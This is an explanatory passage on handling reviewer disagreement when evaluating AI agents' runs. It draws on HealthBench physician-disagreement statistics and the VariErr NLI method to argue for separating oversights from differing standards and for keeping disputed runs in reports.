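When experts disagree, missing information is worth checking for first. In HealthBench, physicians split on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain but the information was adequate. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would probably reduce disagreement but not eliminate it.

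Replacing unusually strict or lenient reviewers may do little to reduce disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench grades, and leaving out the votes of seven outliers barely changed the disagreement rate.

An evaluator can separate oversights from different standards by asking reviewers to judge each other's explanations, as *VariErr NLI* (2024) did for a language task. If Dev reads Ana's objection to the duplicated helper and says he hadn't noticed the original, he made an oversight. If he says her objection is reasonable but he would still merge the patch, they have different standards, and more discussion may only pressure one of them to give in.

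After changing the question or the information, the evaluator should test agreement on new runs, since reviewers will already have discussed the old ones. If agreement is still poor, adding reviewers will give a more precise estimate of the split but won't remove it. The evaluator can still report faults that somebody confirmed by running the code or reading the log and, for everything else, the share of reviewers who objected. If maintainers and outsiders consistently disagree, the evaluator can report their figures separately. The disputed runs should stay in the report, because dropping them would remove much of the borderline work and make the agent's results look more clear-cut than they were.
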